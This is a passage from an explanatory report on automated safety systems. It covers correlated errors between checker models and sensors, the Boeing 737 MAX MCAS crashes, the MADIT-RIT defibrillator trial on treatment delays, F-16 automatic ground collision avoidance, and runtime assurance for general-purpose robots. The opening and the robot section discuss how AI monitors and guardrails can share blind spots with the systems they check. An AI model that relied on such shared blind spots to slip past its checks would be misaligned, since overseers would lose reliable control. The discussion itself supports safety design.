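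A robot's most urgent questions tend to have only two possible answers, which removes much of that warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true-or-false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the judgements were read in another way. The number of errors each model makes matters about as much as the overlap between them, so replacing a good checker with one that is less similar but also less accurate can easily increase the errors that both checkers make.

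### Cameras and lidar

Language models don't normally decide when a car brakes, so these results are only indirect evidence about robots. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects in street scenes. The expected figures below multiply the two miss rates, which assumes that the detectors miss objects independently.

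| | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, expected | Both missed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| All objects within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

A working car would miss far fewer objects, because it combines many frames over time and the test includes distant and partly hidden ones. The more useful finding is that, within 10 metres, the detectors missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would have if their misses were independent, even though they used different physical signals. The second sensor was still well worth having, since lidar alone missed three times as many nearby objects as the pair did.

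Engineers then have to decide what to do when detectors disagree. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) describe three rules: accept an object if any detector reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. For a car, accepting any report gives the fewest missed people and the most needless braking, and requiring unanimity does the reverse. Engineers who use voting therefore still have to choose between risking more wrong actions and risking more missed ones. None of the rules helps if every detector misses the same person.

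Even different kinds of sensors may depend on the same computer, clock or mounting. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not help when faults affect several sensors or arise before the software combines their data, such as when a camera's picture freezes or arrives late. Hardware designers have long known about this problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration damaged all three parts of a redundant system.

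Shared training data is harder to spot than a shared cable. If two companies train their detectors on the same street footage, and almost nobody in it is lying on the road, both detectors may well miss a person who is. Buying the checker from a different supplier would not solve this. Engineers should run all the checkers on the same deliberately difficult cases before fielding the robot, and count how often the checkers fail together. Regulators could reasonably ask for that count, which is more informative than the number of checkers.

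### The Boeing 737 MAX

Checks are still worth having even though they can share errors, but they need to be chosen carefully. MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitched so steeply that it might stall. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, in each case because of false readings from a single sensor. The pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people.

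N-version programming would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Three separately written versions of MCAS would all have received the same false angle-of-attack reading and issued the same command to push the nose down. The original software didn't check one sensor against the other. Boeing's redesigned software compares the two and leaves MCAS inactive if they differ too much.

Suppose that each sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flights. With one sensor, MCAS would wrongly push the nose down that often. If MCAS acted only when two sensors agreed, both would have to be wrong on the same flight, which would happen once in 10 billion flights if their faults were independent. If a tenth of the faults affected both sensors, through ice or a maintenance error, it would happen about once in a million flights. That is far more often than with independent faults, but still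 ten times less often than with one sensor. However, MCAS would be unavailable on about 2 flights in 100,000 because the sensors disagreed.

As with Schiaparelli, a disagreement between sensors does not show which reading is wrong, so comparing them is useful only if the machine has something safe to do when they differ. The 737 MAX does, because pilots can fly it without MCAS. Knight and Leveson describe similar designs from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If the programs disagreed, the system disconnected, since the crew could land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

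## The MADIT-RIT defibrillator trial: how long a machine should wait before acting

In unclear cases, an implanted defibrillator can often wait a few seconds to see whether the danger passes. It cannot disconnect and leave the job to a person, as the Airbus A310's flap system could leave it to the crew, because the patient may already be unconscious. Doctors tested how long the device should wait in a randomised trial of 1,500 people, which provides much stronger evidence than a single accident.

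### What the device decides

The usual device is a small generator under the skin of the chest, with a wire running through a vein into the heart. The wire picks up an electrical signal from each beat, and the software measures the intervals between beats and classifies the rhythm as dangerous if enough of them are short. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that needed 30 intervals at a rate of at least 222 beats a minute, which takes about 8 seconds.

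The most dangerous rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and blood stops flowing. It is generally fatal without treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast but more organised rhythm in the same chambers. It may make a person collapse or cause hardly any symptoms, and it often stops on its own. Fast rhythms can also begin in the heart's upper chambers, but these rarely require a defibrillator.

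The device has two treatments. The first, antitachycardia pacing, is a burst of small, rapid pulses that can interrupt a tachycardia, usually without pain. If pacing fails, or the rhythm is too fast for it, the device charges for a few seconds and delivers a shock. No doctor is present, and the patient may be unable to call one.

A needless shock is painful and often traumatic. *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, a review, discusses how shocks can also injure heart muscle. In MADIT II, an earlier trial, patients who had a needless shock were twice as likely to die, according to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*. That may be partly because sicker patients have more of the rhythms that trigger needless shocks.

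Failures to act are rarer but can be fatal. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy in paediatric patients for primary vs. secondary prevention* describes a patient who died after a device stopped one episode of fibrillation with a shock but failed to sense the fibrillation when it returned. The device had detected fibrillation correctly in a test and was operating as programmed when the patient died.

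### Three settings, 1,500 patients

For years, doctors set defibrillators to treat fast rhythms almost at once, because they assumed that any delay would put patients at risk. MADIT-RIT, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, compared this practice with two more patient settings. The patients had weak hearts but no history of a dangerous ventricular rhythm. Their average age was 63, and 30% were women. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three settings, as the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) describes:

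| Setting | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The main outcome was the first needless therapy, meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not come from the ventricles.

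| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Needless therapy of either kind | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Needless pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| Needless shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The high-rate and delayed settings both cut needless therapy to about a quarter of the conventional rate or less. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.21 for the high-rate setting (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34) and 0.24 for the delayed one (0.15 to 0.40). Nearly all of the reduction was in pacing. The differences in needless shocks were small enough to be due to chance.

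The obvious danger of waiting was that more patients would faint, but fainting did not become more common. Only about 22 people fainted in each group, though, which is too few to rule out a modest increase.

The death rate in the high-rate group was less than half that in the conventional group (hazard ratio 0.45, confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). The hazard ratio for the delayed group was 0.56, but its confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.02 just includes no effect. The result is therefore clearer for the high-rate setting, which left slower rhythms alone and waited only 2.5 seconds to treat faster ones. MADIT-RIT gives good evidence that a defibrillator should act less often, and somewhat weaker evidence that a long wait in itself saves lives.

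### Why waiting helped

The high-rate and delayed settings also reduced treatment of true ventricular rhythms, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6% respectively. Doctors call such treatment "appropriate" because the device identified the right kind of rhythm. If all of it had been necessary, withholding it should have caused more fainting and death.

In *Reassessing the role of antitachycardia pacing in fast ventricular arrhythmias*, Schuger, Daubert and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the trial's data to find out what had happened to those rhythms. They looked only at ventricular rhythms of 200 beats a minute or more, for which the groups differed only in the delay.

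| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to therapy | 3.4 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Patients treated | 59 (11.5%) | 33 (6.6%) | 23 (4.7%) |
| Patients who ended up needing a shock | 18 (3.5%) | 19 (3.8%) | 16 (3.3%) |

Waiting another eleven seconds more than halved the number of patients the device treated, but about as many still needed a shock. The most plausible explanation is that many of the rhythms stopped by themselves during the longer delays, while the persistent ones continued until the device treated them.

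Pacing also appeared to work less well the longer the device waited. When devices tried pacing first, it ended 76% of episodes in the conventional group, 67% in the high-rate group and 58% in the delayed group. Schuger and colleagues think early pacing was credited with ending rhythms that were about to end anyway. Any machine that acts quickly can be misjudged in this way, since a device that treats every false alarm will seem to have an excellent success rate.

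Other studies also support waiting longer. In PainFREE Rx II, an earlier trial, 34% of fast tachycardias in the group assigned to shocks ended while the device was charging, which took about 3.3 seconds, according to *State of the art of ICD programming*. ADVANCE III randomly assigned 1,902 patients to devices that required either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40 before treating. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) report in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* that the longer count reduced therapies by 37% without more fainting or deaths.

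### What the trial leaves open

MADIT-RIT's survival result is based on few deaths. In *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (2014), Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues counted 71 over an average of 1.4 years. Calculating from the percentages gives 34 in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. Heart problems caused 40 deaths, other conditions caused 23, and eight had an unknown cause. A defibrillator setting could hardly have prevented most of the non-cardiac deaths.

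It is also unclear how the conventional setting could have killed people. Needless shocks were about 2 percentage points more common than in the high-rate group and deaths were 3.4 points more common, so the extra shocks could not explain the whole gap even if every one had been fatal. Needless pacing is the other possible cause, because it was so much more frequent. Ruwald and colleagues found that patients who had received needless therapy of either kind died at 2.6 times the rate of other patients (1.28 to 5.31). But that comparison was not randomised, and patients with more irregular hearts would be more likely both to receive needless therapy and to die. Schuger and colleagues found little sign that pacing had turned rhythms into worse ones that needed shocks. The American College of Cardiology called the trial's results "hypothesis generating", which seems right for the deaths but too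 cautious for the fall in needless therapy.

The trial excluded people with chronic or recent atrial fibrillation, a heart attack in the previous three months or the most severe heart failure. Nor did it include people who had already survived a dangerous ventricular rhythm, who are more likely to have another. ADVANCE III filled part of this gap by including such survivors and people with atrial fibrillation, as NEJM Clinician notes, although the manufacturer sponsored it. (Boston Scientific, another manufacturer, funded MADIT-RIT.)

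Ignoring slower rhythms can also harm patients. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* mentions patients whose undiagnosed slow tachycardia led to worsening heart failure or acute liver failure. These are individual case reports, and the same review says pooled trials of longer detection found lower mortality and no increase in fainting. A doctor still has good reason to choose a lower heart-rate threshold for a patient known to have slow tachycardias.

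Waiting is a poor policy for emergencies that do not resolve themselves. Even MADIT-RIT's delayed setting waited only 2.5 seconds at heart rates of 250 beats a minute or more, where fibrillation is most likely. During fibrillation, the heart's signal can weaken until the device no longer detects it. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024) warn in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* that longer delays could make the device more likely to miss fibrillation in this way. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was likewise meant to filter out false alarms, but the car lost braking distance during that second.

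### When to act and when to wait

The earlier rule for choosing between errors applies to defibrillators too. With *p* as the probability of a true emergency, C1 as the cost of a wrong action and C2 as the cost of a missed one, the device should act when

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless shock does 1 unit of harm and leaving a true emergency untreated does 999. The threshold for shocking is then 1 / (1 + 999), or 1 in 1,000. If 10 in every 100 alarms are true emergencies, the probability of an emergency is a hundred times the threshold, so the device should apparently shock every time.

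The formula compares acting now only with never acting, but a defibrillator can also act later. Suppose 80 of the 90 harmless rhythms end within ten seconds, all 10 emergencies continue, and a ten-second delay does 4 units of harm in each emergency because the patient might faint or be harder to revive.

| Policy for 100 alarms | Harm from needless shocks | Harm from late or missed shocks | Total |
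|---|---|---|---|
| Shock at once | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Wait ten seconds, then shock if the rhythm continues | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Never shock | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |

Waiting is the best policy even though a missed emergency is 999 times as bad as a needless shock. After ten seconds, half of the remaining alarms are true emergencies, and the device should certainly act. If the delay did 10 units of harm per emergency instead of 4, waiting would do 110 units of harm in total, and the device should shock at once. The two policies are equally harmful when the delay does 8 units of harm per emergency. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much harm the delay does and how much information the device gains from it. The harm from never acting matters only when there will be no later chance to act, which is why automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft can wait until the last possible moment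 but no longer.

The defibrillators in MADIT-RIT used heart rate and duration as stand-ins for probabilities, which they did not calculate. The delayed setting fits the reasoning well. A faster rhythm is more likely to be an emergency and does more harm each second, and the setting shortened the permitted wait from 60 seconds to 12 and then to 2.5 as the rhythm got faster.

Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic reached a similar conclusion in an editorial published with the trial. Stuart's *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming* quotes him as advising "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then systematically miss some important rhythms, but thought that patients would live longer overall. "Certainty" is too strict a standard, since a 50% chance is ample in the example, but he was unusually frank that a better policy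 can still fail particular people.

### A veto that works

Some people at temporary risk wear a defibrillator outside the body, and they can hold off a shock by pressing a button. De Sensi and colleagues report that 22 of 781 wearers in a European registry did so, 47 times in total. In 24 of these episodes, the device had correctly detected a sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the patient was well enough to press the button. In the other 23, the rhythm came from the heart's upper chambers.

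Patriot's operators also had a veto, but they got most of their information from the machine they were supposed to check. A defibrillator wearer has better evidence, because someone who can press the button still has blood reaching the brain. If the patient has passed out and cannot press it, the device delivers the shock. A human veto can therefore work within seconds if being able to use it is a sign that the action can wait.

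### Needless shocks today

In MADIT II, which began in 1997, 13% of patients with defibrillators had a needless shock within two years, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2025). Rates for conventional devices are now lower, but the improvement has been smaller for newer designs that keep the wire out of the veins.

| Device or patients | Had a needless shock | Period |
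|---|---|---|
| Single-chamber device with a wire through a vein | About 2.5% to 5% | 1 year |
| Device with a wire under the breastbone | 7.1% | 1 year |
| Device with a wire through a vein | 6.3% | 4 years |
| Device with a wire under the skin | 9.6% | 4 years |
| Wearable device | 0.5% | About 2 months |

The one-year figures come from Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026), *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, and the four-year figures from Muhammad, Jamileh and colleagues (2026), *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. The figure for wearable devices comes from De Sensi and colleagues, and at the same rate it would be about 3% over a full year. The studies followed different kinds of patients, so only the two four-year figures, which come from randomised trials, allow a fair comparison.

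Among patients with the wire under the breastbone, more had a needless shock in the first year (7.1%, with an interval of 5.4% to 9.4%) than a needed one (5.9%). The needed shocks ended all 61 separate episodes they treated, and some of those patients would otherwise have died. The most common cause of needless shocks was electrical noise from outside the heart. A longer wait does not help much if the noise continues, so engineers also have to improve the sensing. Five of the study's authors work for Medtronic, which makes the device, but an independent committee judged whether each treatment was appropriate.

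Needless shocks are a bigger problem in children. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (2026) found that 22% had one during a 14-year study, and that these shocks fell markedly after doctors adopted higher thresholds and longer delays in 2013 and 2014. A Swedish study, *Outcomes for patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator at <19 years of age* (2025), found a similar share, 25 of 120 patients, but no significant difference between eras, though with so few patients it could easily have missed one.

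### What doctors can do before and after

A doctor chooses the rate threshold and the delay when the patient receives the device, and can often test it by deliberately starting fibrillation while a team stands by. Those settings can then stay in use for years. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that far more people have devices programmed before the trials than receive new ones each year. The trials' findings can help these patients only if someone changes the old settings.

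After an episode, doctors can read the electrical recording the device stored and work out whether it was right to act. In MADIT-RIT, an independent panel did this. However, the device's memory is small, so new recordings can overwrite old ones before anyone has looked at them.

Doctors can use what they learn to reprogram the device. In an earlier trial of the breastbone device, 73% of patients who kept it after a needless shock did not have another over an average of 19 months, and doctors had reprogrammed most of their devices. But *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, which covers long-term results from a different design, cautions that changes meant to prevent needless shocks may cause the device to miss dangerous rhythms. Remote monitoring has not clearly helped. Across four studies with 1,345 patients, *Enhancing Heart Failure Management* (2025) estimated that it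 reduced the odds of a needless shock by 27%, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 70% reduction to an 81% increase.

Matsumoto and colleagues describe how such a correction nearly went wrong. A 58-year-old woman's device had misclassified atrial fibrillation, which begins in the upper chambers, as ventricular fibrillation. To prevent needless treatment, her doctors set it to classify an episode as over after three apparently normal beats in a row instead of five. When she later had real ventricular fibrillation, the device gave a shock 24 seconds after it began, but the shock failed. Her heart's signal had become so weak that the device missed many of the beats, counted three that looked normal and classified the episode as over.

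A second program in the device monitored the signal between a different pair of electrodes. It detected that the fibrillation was continuing and triggered another shock, which restored her heartbeat. The doctors simulated the episode without this program and found that the same mistake would have happened under the old five-beat rule, so their change was probably not to blame. The second program worked because it had a different signal to check, an advantage that three programs voting on the same weak signal would have lacked. The doctors went back to five beats anyway, made the sensing more sensitive and left the second program on.

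## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a machine that takes control from the pilot

The American F-16 fighter has software that can act for its pilot, much as an implanted defibrillator acts for a patient who may already be unconscious. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the system in 2014. By November 2022, the Air Force credited automatic recoveries with saving 15 people, according to *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022).

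The system is meant to prevent crashes of aircraft that are working properly. A pilot can black out in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, or become disoriented when the inner ear gives a false sense of motion. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Cockpit warnings had not solved the problem. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) notes that false alarms erode pilots' trust and that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a valid warning.

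### From prediction to pull-up

The aircraft gets its position from GPS and looks up the height of the surrounding ground in an onboard digital map. The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with the terrain. It intervenes only when that path touches the terrain profile, which includes a small safety buffer. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

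Just before the system takes control, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other. The pilot can end a recovery at any time and can also switch the system off.

How long the software can wait depends on how much height the recovery needs. At a constant speed *v*, an aircraft diving at an angle *θ* and pulling *n* times gravity loses

height = (*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *θ*) / (*n* − 1)]

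before it is level, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. In a 55-degree dive at 650 knots (334 metres a second), a 5-g pull uses about 1,150 metres, plus whatever the aircraft loses while rolling upright. A 2-g pull would use about 4,050 metres. The software would then have to take over much higher up, where many pilots would still have been about to recover by themselves. The harder the manoeuvre, the longer the software can wait to see whether the pilot will act.

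### The rescue of an unconscious pilot

On 5 May 2016 a trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising air combat in an F-16 over the south-western United States. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying another. Ocho blacked out in a turn that reached about 8.4 g, and his jet began to dive from 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) with its engine at full power.

O'Sullivan radioed "Two, recover" three times as the jet dived at 55 degrees. Auto GCAS began the recovery at about 8,700 feet (2,650 metres) and 650 knots, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). The jet rolled upright, pulled up and levelled off after dropping below 4,400 feet (1,340 metres), according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. It lost about 1,310 metres of height, and the formula accounts for 1,150 of them. The jet was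 descending at 274 metres per second when the recovery began, so the other 160 metres represent about 0.6 seconds, a plausible time for the roll.

Ocho woke to hear O'Sullivan's calls, saw the ground coming and pulled back on the stick. By then the system had started the recovery, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. O'Sullivan had understood the danger immediately but could do nothing except talk. He did not know whether the software or his student had saved the jet until they watched the cockpit recording after landing.

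### Why preventing the crash comes last

The system has to meet three requirements, and the order matters:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets or flies in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

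It makes sense to rank preventing ground crashes last among the system's priorities because a needless takeover could happen on any flight, whereas very few flights are heading for the ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in 100,000 would end in such a crash and the software prevents every one. If it also takes over needlessly once in 1,000 flights, and one needless takeover in 50 causes a crash, it will cause two crashes for each one it prevents.

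The second requirement comes before the third because pilots can switch the system off. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project, describes an open-source version for other aircraft and explains that pilots disable systems that keep interrupting them. Software that could prevent 98% of these crashes would prevent only 49% if pilots left it on for half their flights. A version that intervened less readily and prevented 90%, but stayed on all the time, would save far more people.

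The drawback is that Auto GCAS does nothing when it lacks reliable data. For example, it disables itself if it cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, so that it does not pull the aircraft into the ground. This is a sound fallback because it normally leaves a competent pilot in control, whereas Schiaparelli had no pilot. But if the sensors fail while the pilot is unconscious, nobody is flying the aircraft.

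Auto GCAS has other design limits. It cannot move the throttle, so The Aviationist warns that it might be unable to start a recovery that requires less engine power. It also does not prevent collisions between aircraft. The Air Force has developed a separate system for those and combined it with Auto GCAS, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

### What the record shows

Shapiro reports that the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure by the time the main development tests ended in 2010. Fabara, perhaps counting differently, gives more than 2,000 for the 2010 test project. With no failures in 1,670 independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 560, but only for emergencies like the ones the testers staged.

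The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, whereas Cremedas reports 15 people saved. The difference is probably due to three incidents involving F-22 fighters, which the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one of the three a definite save.

Any such count depends on judging what the pilot would have done without the system. Futurism reports that in two blackouts over Nevada, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Safety Center told Popular Science that their actions alone would have been too late. The F-16 total is at least plausible, because eleven aircraft in eight years is about 1.4 a year, fewer than the 2.6 or so of these crashes the Air Force was having each year before the system existed.

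The VAIL project's claim that the system has reduced F-16 deaths of this kind to zero is harder to accept. On 4 April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, blacked out at 8.56 g while pulling his F-16 through a descending half-loop. He began to move the controls again about one second before the jet hit the ground at 57 degrees nose-down, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The report's executive summary does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash is not evidence that the system failed. But the claim of zero deaths can be true only if it is limited to F-16s with the system fitted and working, or if it defines these deaths in a way that excludes this crash.

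The Air Force could probably have saved more people by starting earlier. Shapiro recounts that the system worked fully in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Once he added them, he concluded that the technology addressed more than three-quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft. Many of the 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004 therefore came after engineers had a working system. Fitting it to the whole fleet would have taken years, so an earlier start could not have prevented all of them, but the people responsible for the delay failed to act when they had plenty of time to consult one another.

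### How pilots came to trust it

Many pilots disliked the idea at first. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, told Cremedas that pilots' attitude used to be "I don't like the computer flying my airplane". Pilots now ask him when their own aircraft will get the system.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots cared most that it did not take over needlessly. Its developers had achieved this by measuring how long pilots themselves would wait before pulling up. Pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

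From these flights, the developers worked out when a takeover would stop feeling premature. The software has to act between that point and the last moment at which a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance budget". Earlier designs had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because 500 metres, though ample in level flight, is too little in a steep dive.

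The pilots also valued seeing the system work in tests, having the arrowheads to show when it was about to act, and recognising the manoeuvre, a wings-level pull at 5 g that they had been trained to fly.

The study cannot show how much each feature contributed, and test pilots who have watched a system work many times are not typical users. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author, had worked on the technology. Still, the finding about needless takeovers fits experience with older warning systems, which pilots often ignored or turned off.

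Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the software to save them, perhaps using the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. They did not measure whether pilots do this. If pilots did take more risks, some of the recoveries counted as saves would be from dangers they would have avoided without the system.

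### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody can test in every situation normally runs the machine. This controller might be a neural network, but in an F-16 it is the pilot. A simpler monitor gives control to a backup with a narrow, well-tested job only when the machine is about to cross a defined safety boundary.

The advantage is that engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. They do not need to predict why a pilot might fly into the ground, because a blackout and a moment's distraction both put the aircraft on a path into the terrain.

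This reverses the roles in Uber's test car, where a person monitored a machine for hours and stopped paying attention. In an F-16, the pilot has a demanding task while software does the monitoring, which it can do for years without the lapses in attention that people have.

The pilot's veto is riskier when the pilot is disoriented than when he or she has blacked out. A pilot who has blacked out cannot cancel the recovery, just as an unconscious wearer of an external defibrillator cannot cancel the shock. But a disoriented pilot is awake and may be convinced that the aircraft is level, so he or she could cancel a recovery that would have saved both pilot and aircraft. The Air Force accepts that risk so that pilots can stop a recovery that is wrong.

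Runtime assurance works well here because the boundary is easy to define and the backup nearly always helps. The ground doesn't move, the map shows its height, and a powerful fighter can almost always climb away from it.

### Small aircraft

Crashes of this kind kill dozens of people a year in private flying and other non-airline operations, according to RTCA's *January Plenaries*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sponsored a study of whether it could certify a version for small single-engine aeroplanes. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, describe 53 test flights, totalling 61.3 hours, in which NASA's software worked through a commercially available autopilot. The software avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and rarely interfered, but the tests also exposed critical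 deficiencies in it.

A small aeroplane cannot simply copy the F-16, because it climbs slowly and certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. But it flies slowly enough to turn in a small space, so the software considers climbing to the left or right as well as straight ahead. With several escape routes, the software can wait longer before taking over.

LeClair and colleagues judge the overall benefit with a risk ratio:

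risk ratio = (collisions outside the design + failed recoveries + collisions the system causes) / collisions without the system.

Suppose 100 collisions would happen without the system. It is designed to stay inactive in 20 of them, for example because the landing gear is down. It fails to prevent 4 of the other 80 and causes 6 new ones. The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is then 30/100, or 0.3, and anything below 1 means fewer collisions overall. But the 6 aircraft in the new collisions would have been safe without the software, and LeClair and colleagues rightly want a stricter limit on causing a collision than on failing to prevent one.

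Their proposed limits still look generous. They would allow a wrong activation that creates a risk of collision up to once in 100,000 flight hours while cruising, and once in 10,000 near an airport. In 2019, American general aviation (civil flying other than scheduled airlines) had 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours. A system that only just met the cruising limit would therefore create a risk of collision about as often as general aviation had a fatal accident. For the system to do more good than harm, pilots would have to cancel most of these activations in time.

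If the system activates wrongly in clear daylight, the pilot can look outside and see that there is no mountain. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments while the aircraft is already turning, so a wrong activation is hardest to recognise in the conditions where the system is most useful. The design limits the harm from a wrong activation by sending every command through the ordinary autopilot, which restricts how sharply the aircraft can respond.

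Sixty-one hours of flying cannot show that an error happens less than once in 100,000 hours. That would take about 300,000 hours without an error. LeClair and colleagues therefore recommend large numbers of simulated flights. These would need to include the awkward conditions that Schiaparelli's simulations left out. Their study is a proposal and does not represent FAA policy.

### Robots that do many jobs

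A general-purpose robot might cook dinner, fold laundry and help an elderly person out of a chair. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues that runtime assurance will probably protect people from some of such a robot's mistakes but not others.

Engineers can define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe states. For example, a robot arm might have to stay below a certain force when touching a person. Engineers have spent decades developing mathematical methods for enforcing such limits, and have used them on cars, drones and walking robots. A simple monitor could enforce a force limit whatever the robot's task and however opaque its main software.

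Other hazards depend on what things mean. Handing someone a blueberry is harmless unless that person is a one-year-old, who could choke on it. A blanket belongs on a bed but not on a space heater. Sinha and colleagues call avoiding such hazards semantic safety, and consider it infeasible to list all the rules in advance. Robots have no equivalent of the F-16's terrain map for these hazards and may lack the sensors to detect them, so a robot that cannot smell may serve spoiled milk.

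Researchers are testing broader guardrails, including language models that check a robot's proposed actions and learned models that predict their consequences. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these guardrails may have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as the robot's. Runtime assurance would then lose much of its benefit, because the monitor would be about as hard to test as the controller. Both might also miss the same hazards if they were trained on similar data.

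Choosing a backup action is also a problem for robots. Climbing is almost always safe for an aircraft close to the ground, but a robot that freezes while supporting someone's weight could let them fall, and a Cruise robotaxi injured someone by carrying out a standard fallback. A robot would need different fallbacks for different tasks, and its software would have to recognise which one applied.

Sinha and colleagues observe that semantic mistakes tend to take longer to cause harm than physical ones. A blanket may lie on a heater for several minutes before it catches fire, whereas a robot's arm can strike someone in a fraction of a second. Engineers could therefore use simple automatic limits for force and speed, and have the robot ask a person before doing something questionable with heat, medicine or food. This is only a partial solution. Too many questions would overwhelm the people answering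 them, as happened to Waymo's helpers during the San Francisco blackout, and the robot must also recognise when to ask. Until it can do so reliably, its makers should restrict what it does unsupervised, starting with jobs where a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

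## British and European law: who answers for the machine

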